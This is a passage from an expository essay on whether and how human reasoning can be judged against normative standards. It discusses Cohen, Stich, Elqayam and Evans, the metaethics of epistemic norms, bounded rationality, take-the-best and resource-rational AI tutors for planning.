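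If Cohen is right, a corrector can only remind people of rules they already follow when they are at their best. That is hard to square with the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. One version uses four cards with half of each card masked:

| Card | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| a | Circle | Masked |
| b | Blank | Masked |
| c | Masked | Circle |
| d | Masked | Blank |

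Participants must say which masks they need to remove to test the statement that every card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. Only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would make the statement false, so the answer is a and d. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. The most common answers were "a and c" and "a" alone.

Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird then unmasked cards a and d, showing a circle on each, for people who had asked to see only card a. Many of them agreed that card d made the statement false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only card a. Inattention is a poor explanation of this mistake, because people defended it with the evidence in front of them, whereas a tired speaker usually corrects a slip once someone points it out. Cohen could still reply that these people had misunderstood the question.

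Stich objects mainly to Cohen's assumption that everyone has the same reasoning competence. Linguists don't assume this about grammar. An Oxford don and a Shetland crofter have different intuitions about which sentences are grammatical, and this causes no trouble because nobody needs to say which dialect is correct. But if people's reasoning competences also differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose between them.

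Cohen could say that each person's competence sets the norms for that person, but then even a stupid inference would be correct for anyone whose own rules permit it. Or Cohen could say that the majority's competence sets the norms for everyone, but most people ignore regression to the mean. For example, a student who gets the top mark in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next, because luck usually contributes to a top mark. If most people's competence doesn't include this principle, the majority standard would make it correct to ignore it.

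### The gambler's fallacy and the experts

Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had attacked Goodman's account itself in 1980. A gambler who has watched red win five times in a row might think that black is due, because he believes that the longer an outcome fails to appear, the more likely it becomes. He still accepts this rule after thinking about it, and it agrees with the bets he considers sensible. By Goodman's account, both the rule and the bets are justified, yet the rule is the gambler's fallacy. On a fair European wheel, the chance of black is 18 in 37 on every spin, whatever came before.

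People have endorsed this rule on reflection. Stich and Nisbett quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée, which taught that the longer a die goes without landing on a particular face, the more likely that face becomes, until it is almost certain to come up.

They concluded that it matters who has reached the equilibrium. On their account, someone who calls an inference unjustified is comparing it with the rules that experts accept after reflection. This fits the fact that many people find regression to the mean counter-intuitive at first, but start to distrust their intuition when they learn that statisticians accept it. Their account also allows psychologists to criticize the majority, just as a physicist can say that most people misunderstand motion. And if competence comes partly from learning, as Stich argues, teaching can improve it.

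Identifying the experts is difficult. Coppée wrote the textbook, so his students had reason to count him as an expert. If the experts are the people who reason best, nobody can identify them without already having a standard of good reasoning. If they are instead whoever a community defers to, then consulting the stars counts as good reasoning in a community that defers to astrologers. An AI system raises the same problem. Its skill at proving theorems makes it an expert on what follows from the axioms of probability, but whether people ought to obey those axioms is a different question.

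Defenders of Goodman's method also replied that the gambler should test his rule against more than his judgements about cases. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels, building on Rawls, distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. Narrow equilibrium covers only rules and judgements about cases, while wide equilibrium also includes background theories and the arguments for rival views. The gambler presumably believes that a roulette wheel is a machine and that nothing inside it keeps track of earlier spins. He could also look up how often black has followed five reds. His rule fits badly with all this, so he would probably give it up if he took it into account.

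This answers the simple version of the example for Goodman's account, but it doesn't help Cohen. Rules that people still accept after checking them against physics and probability theory needn't match anyone's untaught intuitions, so step 3 of Cohen's argument fails. Wide reflection also doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same conclusions. A gambler who believes that fate balances good luck with bad, and who has an explanation for every unfavourable record, may have beliefs that fit together well. Defenders can say that he would abandon them with more information and more time to think, but then the rule's authority rests on an idealized judgement that he has never made.

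### Reasoning as a means to what a person values

By 1990, in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich had given up the appeal to experts too. He argued that studying the everyday idea of a justified belief only reveals which idea one culture happened to inherit. Other cultures may have different ideas, and a person needs some reason to care whether her beliefs are justified in the local sense. Stich proposed judging reasoning as a tool, so that one way of reasoning is better than another if it is more likely to bring about what the person values for its own sake, such as health, friendship or knowledge.

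Stich extended this view to truth. Suppose a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. He would have lived if he had falsely believed that it left an hour later. True beliefs usually help people get what they want, so one unlucky case proves little. But habits of thought can also be useful while producing mostly false beliefs. Stich had already described experiments in which John Garcia's group gave rats food with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided the flavour from then on, although the food had been harmless. If most illnesses in the wild have other causes, rats with this habit will usually be wrong about what made them ill. The habit may still be worth having, because eating a good food less often does a rat little harm, while eating a poison twice may kill it.

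This view answers the question of why anyone should care about a standard, but it has some odd results. If a millionaire paid people to be 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't, arriving at both opinions would be good reasoning for anyone who wanted the money. In 2003, the philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a counterexample in which a woman wants to watch a film without knowing how it ends, but somebody tells her the ending. Believing what she was told serves none of her goals and frustrates one of them, yet she now has excellent reason to believe it.

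A pragmatist can answer that the general habit of believing good evidence serves her well, even if it spoils this film. That seems true, and it explains why the habit is worth having, but Kelly asks what she has reason to believe now. Pragmatism is more convincing as advice about which habits to develop than as an account of what evidence supports. A pragmatist corrector would also have to leave useful false beliefs alone, and perhaps even encourage them.

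### Can data choose between standards?

In the late 1990s the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to settle disputes about norms by looking at who gave which answer. They started from Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that the better people understand a principle of reasoning, the more likely they are to accept it. Stanovich added that if greater understanding moves people towards one answer, that is a clue the answer is correct. He and West therefore gave students a range of reasoning problems and compared their answers with their scores on tests of ability.

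On the selection task, the abler students were more likely to choose cards a and d. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had defended the more popular choices, arguing that participants treat the statement as a hypothesis about whether one thing depends on another and pick the cards they can expect to be most informative. Stanovich and West took the abler students' answers as evidence that deductive logic, and not this theory of information, is the right standard for the task. Their method didn't always support the textbook answer, however. On some problems like the one about the taxicab, they did not find that abler students used the base rate more.

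Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, argue that no result of this kind could settle what the right standard is. For most reasoning tasks, researchers can choose between several formal systems that count different answers as correct. Elqayam and Evans call the need to choose the arbitration problem. Data can show which theory best describes how people think, but a conclusion about how they ought to think doesn't follow from facts about what they do. The following inference has the same fault:

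- People have a natural fear of heights.
- Therefore, people should not fly in aeroplanes.

The argument that people should act on their fears because those fears are natural becomes valid if we add the premise that people should act on their natural fears, but then that premise needs a defence. Stanovich and West likewise needed the premise that able people's answers are correct. Stanovich acknowledged the problem in 1999, but said that if this was a fallacy, many of the best minds in cognitive science seemed to be committing it. Elqayam and Evans agreed that many of them were, and suggested that this might be a problem for the field.

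The selection task shows why the extra premise matters. Stanovich and West based the norm on the 10 to 20% of participants who gave the logical answer, while Oaksford and Chater, as Elqayam and Evans read them, based it on the majority. The two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data, and the data don't show which group to follow.

Ability is also a doubtful guide because, as the psychologist Valerie Thompson points out in a commentary on Elqayam and Evans, the link with ability may reflect how well people take in the instructions more than how well they reason. Tests of ability also reward some kinds of reasoning and not others. Stanovich and West later dropped the strategy, and in 2008 they reported that several biases have no connection with ability. Their early results may still matter to the dispute with Cohen. In another commentary, Wesley Buckwalter and Stich say that the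 objection about differing competences had made little progress because nobody had shown that people's competences differ much. They think Stanovich's data go a long way towards showing that they do.

Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to describe how people reason, as linguists describe how people speak, and to stop marking answers right or wrong. A schoolteacher tells children that "I don't know nothing" is bad English, whereas a linguist records that some dialects form negatives this way and works out the rule. Elqayam and Evans make an exception for attempts to improve thinking, such as a therapy that teaches compulsive gamblers about probability. A therapist needs a standard, but has to adopt it before the research begins instead of drawing it from the results. Their argument therefore allows for correcting people's reasoning, provided that the standard doesn't come from a survey of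 how people think.

### The critics, and tasks that set their own standard

Many of the commentaries printed with the article defended norms. Oaksford and Chater denied that they had derived a norm from data. They said that probability theory gets its authority from consistency arguments such as the Dutch book, while experiments show which problem people are trying to solve. Ulrike Hahn made a similar point. This is a good answer to the charge of deriving "ought" from "is", but it makes the authority of probability theory depend on the Dutch book argument, which shows a fault in someone's bets more clearly than a fault in her beliefs.

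For the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, rules of reasoning get their authority from leading people to true beliefs and away from false ones. Classical logic qualifies because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If people ought to seek the truth, and research shows that a certain method is the best way to find it, then they ought to use that method. Evidence can therefore support a norm once an aim is in place, but no experiment can supply the aim. This standard can disagree with Stich's, as the example of the rats shows, because a habit that is usually wrong can still serve an animal well.

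The psychologist Raymond Nickerson asked what the authority of a formal system could rest on, if not the fact that people find it compelling. In their response, Elqayam and Evans describe reflective equilibrium as one of several attempts to get from "is" to "ought". It assumes from the start that norms and practice can justify each other, and they argue that such attempts can't support norms that hold for everyone. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a single universal standard, but less so for someone who wants to correct a particular person and can begin from what that person already accepts.

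Other critics doubted that the arbitration problem is as common as Elqayam and Evans suggest. Vittorio Girotto recalled an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman gave people a list of 19 men's names and 20 women's names. Participants wrongly judged that there were more men, and nobody has proposed a competing standard of arithmetic by which their answer would be correct.

In 2022 the philosopher Aliya Dewey argued that the problem disappears for any well-designed task. The instructions establish, explicitly or implicitly, what would count as a solution, so the norm is fixed before anyone answers and doesn't depend on what participants wanted or what most of them did. If the task is to identify which cards could show that a statement is false, the answer is a and d, even if checking card c might be sensible in other circumstances. Joëlle Proust had made a related point in a commentary on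 Elqayam and Evans. Remembering accurately and remembering exhaustively are different tasks with different standards of success, and people may choose which task to attempt but not the standard that applies to it.

This reply is the most useful one for designing experiments, though it shifts some of the dispute to which tasks are well designed. Elqayam and Evans discuss a puzzle set on an island where some inhabitants always lie and the rest always tell the truth. One of them says, "I am a liar, and snow is black." Most participants say they can't tell which kind of person is speaking. On the usual rule, one false part makes the whole statement false, so the speaker must be a liar. But "I am a liar" is a version of an ancient paradox, and logicians have developed many systems for sentences with paradoxical parts. The instructions don't specify which system to use. Dewey would have to call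 the task unfinished, and perhaps the Linda problem too, since "probable" has more than one ordinary meaning.

A task's norm also has limited authority over the person doing the task. Someone who gives the wrong answer has failed at the task, but may have reasoned well about a different question. Outside the laboratory, people have no instructions that define the task. A man wondering whether to trust his brother-in-law with his savings has to decide for himself how much certainty he needs and which evidence counts. A corrector can apply a task's norm to someone only after establishing that the person is trying to do that task.

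### Are there facts about how people ought to reason?

Philosophers have asked whether moral claims state facts, and if so, what kind of facts. They now ask the same about claims such as "the gambler ought not to believe that black is due". Each of the four main positions gives a different account of what it would mean to correct the gambler.

| View | What it means for a rule of reasoning to be correct | What correcting the gambler amounts to |
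|---|---|---|
| Realism | It matches the facts about what evidence supports, which don't depend on anyone's opinion | Telling him about a fact he has missed |
| Constructivism | It follows from commitments that every reasoner has, or from a suitable procedure such as reflective equilibrium | Showing him what his own commitments require |
| Expressivism | Calling a rule correct expresses acceptance of it and doesn't describe a further fact | Trying to get him to share a norm that the corrector accepts |
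| Relativism | It belongs to the system of rules that a person or community uses | Showing him that he has broken the rules of his own system |

Realism most easily explains how Coppée and all his readers could have been wrong together. It has more trouble explaining how anyone finds out what the facts are. A realist can use reflective equilibrium to discover them, much as a detective looks for a story that fits all the clues, but has to explain why judgements that fit together are likely to match facts that don't depend on those judgements.

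Constructivists avoid that problem because they hold that the commitments or the procedure make the rule correct. Christine Korsgaard has defended a view of this kind about action, on which the requirements of rationality come from what it takes to be an agent. David Enoch objected in 2006 that a person could ask why she should be an agent rather than something very similar that lacks those commitments. The objection has less force for belief, because hardly anyone could give up having beliefs. But the commitments that come with simply having beliefs may not settle much. They might forbid an open contradiction without determining which prior to start from. The gambler who believes in fate may not have violated any of them.

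The expressivist Allan Gibbard argued in 1990 that to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. On this view, correcting someone's reasoning can look like mere persuasion, no different from clever advertising. Gibbard can partly answer this objection, because the norms a person accepts can apply to people who reject them, and to herself in imagined situations where she no longer accepts them. An expressivist can therefore say that the gambler would be wrong even if everyone agreed with him. She can also accept norms about how to change people's minds, and so object to flattery and tricks. But she can't settle a disagreement with someone whose norms differ by appealing to a further fact that is independent of everyone's norms.

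Relativism easily accommodates the possibility that competences differ, and it needs no mysterious facts. But it faces Stich's objection to Cohen, that a foolish inference doesn't become sensible because it follows someone's own rules. Paul Boghossian added in 2006 that relativists have trouble recommending their own view, because if the arguments for it are good only by the relativist's system, people with other systems have no reason to accept them. A relativist can reply that most people share enough of her system for the arguments to count for them too, but then the case for relativism still holds only for people who share enough of that system.

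In ordinary cases the four views lead to much the same correction. The typical gambler wants to win, believes that the wheel is a machine and would accept a count of past spins as evidence. A corrector can show him that his rule conflicts with all of this, whichever view is true. The views differ on the gambler whose belief in fate fits with everything else he thinks. A realist can say that he is mistaken about what the evidence supports, and an expressivist can condemn his belief by her own norms. A relativist can say only that he would be wrong by some other system, and a constructivist has to find one of the gambler's commitments that conflicts with the belief or admit that there isn't one.

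### Companions in guilt

Someone might reject all four positions and say that no claim about what people ought to believe is true. J. L. Mackie defended a similar view about morality in 1977, called error theory, which holds that all claims about moral obligation are false. He argued that moral facts would have to give people reasons to act whatever they wanted, and that such facts would be too strange to exist.

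Defenders of morality reply that facts about what one ought to believe would be just as strange. A man who sees overwhelming evidence that his business is failing ought to believe it, however much he would like not to. If such facts are acceptable, their strangeness can't be a good objection to moral facts. Because it defends moral facts by pointing out that other facts share their supposed fault, this is called a "companions in guilt" argument. Terence Cuneo gave a detailed version in 2007, which at its simplest runs:

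1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people ought to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. Therefore, there are moral facts.

Critics of the first premise try to find a difference between the two kinds of fact. Chris Heathwood suggested in 2009 that calling a belief justified may just be describing how probable the evidence makes it. On this view, the claim that the gambler has no good evidence for black is an ordinary description and places no strange demand on him. But as the taxicab case showed, evidence makes a claim probable only in combination with a prior, and someone has to say which priors are acceptable. Even with the probabilities settled, the gambler can ask why he should be confident of what is probable. Heathwood's suggestion works only if that question is not separate from the question of what is probable.

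Another proposed difference is that epistemic demands depend on desires, while moral ones supposedly don't. On this view, people ought to follow the evidence only because they want true beliefs. Kelly's film example counts against this view, since the woman has reason to believe the ending even though she would rather not have a true belief about it.

The second premise looks safe, because denying it seems self-defeating. If there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe, nobody ought to believe Mackie's conclusion, or any other. Error theorists such as Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer answer that an argument can have true premises and a true conclusion even if no one has a reason to believe it, just as a sentence in an unopened book can be true. Their position is consistent but awkward to argue for, because error theorists can't tell opponents that they ought to be persuaded.

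Cuneo's argument does make it hard to insist that the gambler is irrational whatever he wants while dismissing morality because its demands don't depend on desires. It gives less support to realism, because a relativist or an expressivist can agree that morality and reasoning are alike and give the same kind of account of both. The existence of epistemic facts also doesn't show which standards are correct, so somebody could accept every step of the argument and still side with either juror.

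Even an error theorist could do much of what a corrector does. She could tell the gambler that the chance of black hasn't changed, that his beliefs conflict with one another and that he will probably lose money, but she couldn't truthfully add that he ought to change his mind.

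## Standards for minds with limited time and memory

A standard of reasoning can be fully authoritative and still require more than people can do. Suppose a woman's beliefs concern 60 simple statements, each of which is true or false. To check directly whether her beliefs are consistent, she has to search for a combination of truth values for the statements that makes all her beliefs true. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. At one per second, the search could take 36 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Better methods would avoid much of this work, but nobody can apply them mentally to everything they believe.

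An unreachable standard can still measure how far someone's answer is from the best one. But it is a poor target for correction because it doesn't show which shortfalls they could have avoided. Trying to meet it may also take time they need for something else.

### Simon and bounded rationality

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, criticized "economic man", the imaginary person who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can always calculate which option is best. Simon wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Theories of choice already treated some limits as fixed, such as which options are available, and Simon pointed out that some of these limits may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". A person's memory limits which methods of choosing she can use, just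 as an animal's top speed limits where it can choose to go.

A shortcut can greatly reduce the number of variations a chess player has to examine. Simon estimated that, from the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player can instead look for a position that is clearly won, find a move that might lead there, and check the opponent's replies. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

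If someone selling a house gets offers one at a time and has to answer each before seeing the next, she can't simply pick the highest. She might instead decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it. Simon later called this satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

Simon allowed that people's shortcuts may not be the best ones, even for the amount of calculation they can manage. An AI can therefore criticize a person's shortcut, but it should compare the shortcut with other methods the person could have used.

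### A rule that ignores most of the evidence

Gigerenzer judges a shortcut by how well it works in a particular environment, a standard he calls ecological rationality. His best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

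The rule uses cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. As Gigerenzer and colleagues (2008) define it, the validity of a cue is

v = R / (R + W)

R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city, and W is the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which both cities have the feature, or neither does, don't count. The football cue had a validity of 0.87, so when only one of two cities had a team, that city was the larger one 87% of the time.

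Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and picks the city that this cue favours. Suppose neither city is the national capital, but one hosts major trade fairs and the other doesn't. The rule picks the trade-fair city, even if the other has a university, a football team and better trains.

Ignoring evidence can improve accuracy, even though it looks like a mistake. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared several methods on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

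| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting all cues equally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each cue a weight and adds the weighted cues. It was most accurate on the cases used to set the weights and least accurate on new ones. Because the weights were based on few cases, some reflected accidents in the data, a problem called overfitting. Take-the-best estimates less from the data, so it is less prone to overfitting.

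Take-the-best therefore does well when data is scarce. It also does well when the top cue outweighs all the later ones combined. If the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to only 7, less than the first, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 6, and ignoring them will sometimes lead to a worse answer. With weights like these and plenty of data, the weighted sum should be more accurate.

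Take-the-best beat regression by only three percentage points, and it used an order of cues that the researchers' program had worked out. Someone who relies on her own impression of which cues are best may do worse. The result still shows that a corrector can't assume that a person who ignored relevant evidence reasoned badly.

The rule can also conflict with coherence. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recognized that a stricter version, which decides only when it is known that one city has a feature and the other lacks it, can produce circular judgements:

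| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | Yes | No | Unknown |
| City B | Unknown | Yes | No |
| City C | No | Unknown | Yes |

The person judges from the first cue that A is larger than C, from the second that B is larger than A, and from the third that C is larger than B. A corrector would be right to say that at least one of these judgements is false. But it doesn't follow that she should give up the rule, which may still be right more often than any other rule she could use.

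### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Take-the-best sometimes saves effort and improves accuracy at once. More often, people have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and ecological rationality has no general formula for how much. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, proposed one, which they later developed with Frederick Callaway in a book, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026). They define the best way of thinking for a given person and environment as the heuristic h that maximizes

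E[utility of the result] − E[cost of thinking]

Both terms are averages over the situations in which the person would use the heuristic. The cost is what she gives up by spending her time and attention on this decision instead of on others. The comparison includes only heuristics that her brain can carry out, so by definition she can meet the standard.

Suppose a woman needs a new phone contract and values her time at $15 an hour. Reading every contract takes three hours and saves her $60 on average. Asking a well-informed friend takes half an hour and saves her $45. After subtracting the value of her time, reading everything is worth $60 − $45 = $15 and asking the friend is worth $45 − $7.50 = $37.50, so she should ask the friend. If she were buying the same contract for 100 employees, she should read every contract, because that would be worth $6,000 − $45 = $5,955, while asking the friend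 would be worth $4,500 − $7.50 = $4,492.50.

She doesn't have to do this calculation herself. If she did, she would also need to decide how long to spend on it, and then how long to spend on that decision. Lieder and Griffiths think that people mostly get good heuristics from evolution, experience and one another. They also expect even a resource-rational person to think too little sometimes and too much at other times, because a perfect method for choosing heuristics would take too much computation. One bad decision is therefore weak evidence that someone's way of thinking is bad.

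People can still fall short of this standard, sometimes by taking too long to decide. In one kind of experiment, participants watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. Waiting improves accuracy but leaves time for fewer judgements. In 2006 Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out how much evidence a participant should collect before answering to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths cite a comparison in which people collected more than this optimal amount, although psychologists often accuse people of deciding too quickly.

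### Putting a price on each step of thought

A resource-rational standard can also grade the steps that lead to a decision. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built an automatic tutor that does this. They began with a game in which a player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps, collecting the reward at each location. The rewards may be negative, and all are hidden at first, but before moving the player can click on any of them to reveal it for $1. Each click represents a step of thinking, such as imagining where a plan would lead, so the researchers can see how players plan as well as what they choose.

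The researchers described the player's planning as a metalevel Markov decision process, which treats thinking as a series of choices about what to think about next. It has four parts:

- Belief states: everything the player might know at some point, such as that one corner holds $48 and that she has uncovered nothing else.
- Computations: the steps available to her, which are to uncover a location or to stop and move.
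- Transitions: the probability that a computation will take her from one belief state to another.
- Rewards: the fee for each computation, and the amount she can expect to collect once she stops.

The value of doing computation c in belief state b is then

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

Here b′ is what she believes after the computation, r is the immediate reward or fee, and the maximum is over the computations c′ she could do next. A click is therefore worth what it lets her do later, minus its fee. The best strategy always chooses the computation with the highest value. In this small game, a computer can find all the values exactly by starting from the states where she has nothing left to learn and working backwards.

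The size of a mistake follows directly:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

The loss is the value of the best available step minus the value of the step she took, so it is zero if she took the best step.

The web's rewards get larger towards the edge, just as the results of years of work can matter more in life than tonight's entertainment. Before the player clicks, every route has an expected reward of zero. Suppose she could make only one click. She would go there if it revealed a positive number, and if the number was negative, she would take another route, which would still be worth zero on average.

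| Location she uncovers | Possible rewards, all equally likely | Value of a single click |
|---|---|---|
| First step | −4, −2, +2, +4 | $0.50 |
| Second step | −8, −4, +4, +8 | $2 |
| Final destination | −48, −24, +24, +48 | $17 |

For example, the reward at a final destination is positive half the time and averages $36 when it is, so the click is worth 0.5 × $36 − $1 = $17. In this simplified game, looking at the first step instead would earn $16.50 less on average, and moving without looking would earn $17 less. The full calculation also includes the value of later clicks, but looking at the final destinations first is still the better choice.

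If the player finds a +48, she should stop clicking and go there. Even with the worst rewards on the way, that route pays 48 − 8 − 4 = $36, and no route to a smaller prize can pay more. Another +48 might have a better route, but searching for it isn't worth the fees, so thinking for too long also counts as an error. If the player has inspected every destination and one is better than the rest, she should also go straight there. If they tie, she should work backwards until one route is ahead.

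### What people learned from the tutor

After each click, the tutor compares the player's choice with the best one. If she made a mistake, it shows her which locations she should have uncovered and makes her wait, longer if the loss is larger. Callaway and colleagues compared this feedback on thinking with feedback on actions, such as "You should have gone left", and with practice alone. Everyone then played without feedback. A score of 0 means choosing routes at random, and 100 means playing optimally.

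| Test after training | Feedback on thinking | Feedback on actions | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spider game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning game, straight away | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight-planning game, after 24 hours | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web in which all steps matter equally | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the spider game, feedback on actions was no better than no feedback. A player who looks in the wrong places may still pick the best route by luck, so praising the result doesn't improve the method. Players given feedback on their thinking looked first at a final destination in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those given no feedback. This difference accounted for their whole advantage.

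The flight-planning game had five steps instead of three and charged three times as much for information, but its largest rewards also came last. The advantage of feedback on thinking carried over to this game and lasted at least a day. In a separate experiment on the two parts of the tutor's feedback, delays and advice, players improved reliably only when they received both. They scored 87.5 with both, 77.7 with delays alone, 71.8 with advice alone and 75.8 with neither.

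The road trip was a harder test of whether the lesson would transfer. Participants looked up hotel prices to plan a cheap trip that had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so it made sense to check them first. People who had trained with the tutor did this on 46.3% of trips, compared with 39.4% for the other two groups that had practised on the web. They planned cheaper trips than those who had practised without feedback, but not reliably cheaper than those who had feedback on their actions. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in real life, because both tasks were part of one online session, which made the connection easier to notice.

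Another experiment suggests that players had learned a particular habit rather than how to find a good strategy. They kept inspecting final destinations first in a new environment where this neither helped nor hurt much. Callaway and colleagues concluded that tutors like this one need to teach people when a strategy applies before being used outside the laboratory.

### When the model of the world is wrong

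The tutor can recognize a mistake only because researchers gave it an exact description of the game. Language-model advisers can comment on almost any problem, but they seldom have the complete description needed to calculate a loss. To build a tutor for everyday life, someone would have to describe the decisions people face, and those descriptions will contain mistakes.

Kemtur, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models* that a strategy that is perfect for a wrong description of a task can do arbitrarily badly in the real world. For example, someone might remember only the last stage of a task and wrongly describe the earlier stages as similar to it. A tutor based on this description would teach people to look in the wrong places and penalize them for looking in the right ones.

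They treated the description as evidence. In their test problems, each description could have come from any of 11 environments. The program used Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each environment was, then looked for a strategy that worked well on average across them. This raised the average score of their best method from 42.5 to 53.3 in simulations, which is 99% of the benefit that planning could provide. People also learned from the new tutor when the description was badly biased, while conventional tutors no longer helped.

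The test favoured the program, which was given the possible memory errors and how often each occurred. Kemtur and colleagues called their account of those errors simplistic and meant it as a placeholder. Mehta, Jain and colleagues (2022) continued the work in *Leveraging machine learning to automatically derive robust decision strategies from imperfect models*, but any such method still depends on a good guess about the errors in descriptions.

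Real planning also rarely gives certain answers. Thinking about which bus to catch produces an estimate of when it will arrive, and thinking again may improve the estimate. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024) built a tutor for this kind of problem in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*. Players planned a route through 60 airports. Each click gave a noisy estimate of an airport's value, so it could be useful to click on the same airport several times.

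This game is too large to solve exactly, so the program estimates each click's value by looking one step ahead. It multiplies the chance that the click will change the player's plan by the expected improvement if it does, then subtracts the click's cost. To make learning easier, training began with eight airports and a choice of two clicks, and gradually built up to the full map. In an experiment with 330 people, training with the tutor substantially improved planning.

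However, the tutor in the experiment used an early version of the calculation, and the researchers later found a better one. A tutor that uses approximate values may penalize a click that is better than the one it recommends.

### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

In these games the researchers set the value of each location and the charge for each click. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly how much weight to give a minute of a particular person's concentration. This is a serious problem for resource rationality as a standard, because anyone who is free to choose that weight can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

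A theorist can make any method count as the right one under the formula by assuming that it took the person no effort and that every other method would have taken an enormous amount. A corrector that reasoned like this would never find an error. For example, a man who books the first hotel on a list of 50 did the right thing if comparing hotels is very tiring for him. If he compares all 50 and saves only $2, that was also right, provided he finds comparing them effortless.

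Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raised versions of this worry. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford noted that researchers had no principled way to decide which limits to assume, and that their assumptions differed widely. Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell objected that researchers also choose how to represent the problem a person faces, and that the person may represent it quite differently.

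Lieder and Griffiths replied that their method does restrict which limits researchers can assume, because they should base those limits on evidence or test them. For example, a psychologist could measure how long people take to recall a price in one experiment and use that figure to predict their choices in another. If the prediction failed, she couldn't simply pick a new figure. Researchers can also test a supposed limit by simplifying the task. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin reported in their commentary that six- and seven-year-olds, who often seem unable to combine evidence properly, did so as well as adults when the task was simple enough. This suggests that the children had the basic ability, and that the harder tasks made too many other demands on them.

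That is a good reply when someone has measured people's limits independently. Lieder and Griffiths admit that it is often hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad strategy or a real limit. They suggest assuming that people use their resources optimally and inferring the limits from their behaviour. This may be reasonable for a psychologist describing the mind, but an AI that corrects reasoning can't do it, because the assumption rules out the errors it is looking for. Research on improvable choices avoids inferring limits from behaviour by comparing people with a perfect optimizer, but this comparison can't show how much of the gap people could have closed.

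The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked in another commentary why people ought to be resource-rational, and how far they may depart from the optimum before the departure counts as an error. Lieder and Griffiths answered that expected utility theory justifies the standard, since a resource-rational mind gets the most utility it can within its limits. Disputes about that theory therefore apply to the standard too, including the one over the mother who tosses a coin to choose between her children. Lieder and Griffiths replied to the second question that researchers should judge people relative to their own goals, limits and environment, and should say exactly which kind of rationality they are testing, but they gave no figure for how large a departure must be to count as an error.

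### Advice from a stronger reasoner

The best heuristic for a person is the best one their brain can carry out, so it may differ between two people who want the same thing and know the same facts. A method that is best for a powerful reasoner may be bad for a weaker one, even if the powerful reasoner makes no mistakes.

Suppose a chess program finds a move that wins by force, but only if the player then finds the only good move on each of her next five turns. If she misses any, she loses. The program will find all five. A club player with an 80% chance of finding each will find all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a quieter move gives her a 60% chance of winning, she should play that, although the program would be right to play the first move itself.

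The tutor experiments contain a milder example. In the web where all steps mattered equally, the optimal strategy had a complicated rule for when to stop looking. Even after training with the tutor, players used a sophisticated strategy similar to the optimal one only 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% without feedback. Their scores still improved, so trying to teach a difficult strategy did no harm here. A tutor could instead search for the best strategy that people can learn, but it would need information about what they can learn.

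Heindrich and colleagues note that the right remedy depends on why people choose badly. If they use poor heuristics, teaching them better ones should help. If good decisions are beyond their mental capacity, there is a case for leaving some decisions partly to computers. The advantage of teaching is that people can still use a strategy they have learned when no computer is available.

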